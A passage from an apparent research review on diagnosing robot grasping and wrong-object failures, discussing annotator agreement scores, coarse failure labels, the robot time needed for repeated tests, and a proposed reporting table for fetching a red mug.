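Researchers often support their failure labels by showing that different people assign the same ones. The usual measure is kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. An audit in GTP-FA, a study that counted grasp-side failures separately, found a very high kappa of 0.908 between labellers.

Agreement between annotators shows that they saw the same events and applied the same rules. Two annotators who watch a robot lift a blue mug when asked for a different object will agree that it took the wrong one. If their instructions place every wrong object under "language grounding", they will also agree on that label, even if a tinted lamp caused the error. Kappa, a measure of agreement, would be just as high if the instructions used the label "perception" instead.

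Agreement scores can also measure different things. Ye and colleagues report a score of 0.86 on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, but their annotators were rating the quality of annotations on a four-level scale. In the tests by Du and colleagues, the AI judge and the human annotators had a kappa of 0.600 on the category of failure. The annotators then reviewed each disagreement and accepted most of the judge's answers, which raised agreement above 90%. Many of these cases involved two faults in one action, such as a shallow grip that also tipped the object over. The higher figure shows that the judge's answers were defensible, but it does not measure independent agreement, because the annotators had already seen those answers.

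A proper test of cause labels needs failures with known causes, as in the check suggested earlier for activation patching.

### When a coarse label is enough

An engineer may not need to know the cause to make progress. GTP-FA cut grasp-side failures from 161 to 19 out of 250. "Grasp-side" covers many possible faults, including a poor estimate of the object's position and a weak grip, but the category was narrow enough to guide the repair.

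Coarse reports can also help a robot recover during an attempt. Ye and colleagues used their model to monitor a real robot and suggest corrections, either a new sequence of steps or a direction to move the gripper. Success across four tasks rose by 29.1% in relative terms. "Move left" is good advice whether the arm drifted or the network misjudged the mug's position, because both errors leave the gripper too far to the right.

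If a robot habitually lifts the blue mug, the same advice would guide it to the red one for that attempt but leave the habit in place. A coarse label is therefore enough when the same repair works for every cause the label covers. Grasping problems often meet this condition, since more practice with the object can improve both the estimate of its position and the grip. Wrong-object failures usually don't, since a habit and a calibration error need different repairs.

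### The cost of asking again

Distinguishing these causes takes more attempts, and each attempt on a real robot takes time. Tien-Smith and colleagues ran 900 attempts with each of three policies. Each attempt could last up to 60 seconds, so each policy needed up to 15 hours of robot time, not counting resetting the objects by hand. Yu and Qiu recorded 181 failures in 320 attempts. Repeating each failure ten times with a changed instruction would have required another 1,810 attempts.

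Researchers also cannot always postpone the extra attempts, because the test conditions may be different on another day. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting arrangements. When they repeated the same arrangements after someone reorganised the laboratory, the policy failed all eight attempts.

Their recommendations for ordinary evaluations cover much of what is needed for a diagnosis. Someone other than the evaluator should write a detailed definition of success in advance. Researchers should match the starting arrangements, for example by laying a reference photograph over the camera image. They should also alternate between policies in one session without telling the evaluator which is running. The evaluator should answer a set of yes-or-no questions about each attempt.

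Three additions would make such a report much more useful for wrong-object failures. The table applies them to a robot asked to fetch the red mug.

| Entry | What to record | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of success | For example, "the red mug is ten centimetres above the table for three seconds" | Prevents disputes about what failed |
| Starting arrangement | A photograph and the position of each mug | Allows others to repeat the attempt |
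| Steps completed | Whether the hand approached, touched, lifted and held the red mug | Locates the failure |
| Object contacted | The first object touched and any object lifted, including "none" | Separates a wrong object from an empty grasp |
| Red mug alone | Success in ten attempts with the mug in the same place | Tests whether the robot can locate and lift it |
| Instruction swap | Which mug the robot takes in ten attempts when asked for the blue one | Tests whether the request affects the choice |
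| Cause | The explanations that remain, or "not established" | Keeps the event separate from its interpretation |

Recording which object the robot touched would complement approach scores such as INT-ACT's. In a crowded scene, the evaluator should also note whether the contact looked like a deliberate grasp or a collision.

Suppose the robot lifts the blue mug in all ten original attempts, lifts the red mug nine times out of ten when it is alone, and lifts the blue mug every time someone asks for it. A constant drift, an inability to grip the red mug and a simple swap of the two colours are then all poor explanations. The report could state that the robot fails to select the red mug when both are present, and list a habit, a replayed motion and a binding failure as possible causes. To narrow these down, the researchers would need to change the setup further, for example by swapping the mugs.

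If the robot instead closes its gripper to the right of the red mug when the mug is alone, the report should give an error in position or movement as the cause. A study that recorded only "wrong object" would have put both robots in the same category.

The two extra tests add 20 attempts for each combination of task and policy. Yu and Qiu tested 16 combinations, so the extra tests would add 320 attempts and double the size of their evaluation. Researchers could reduce the number of attempts by running the extra tests only on tasks where the robot touched the wrong object, as long as they do so in the same session.
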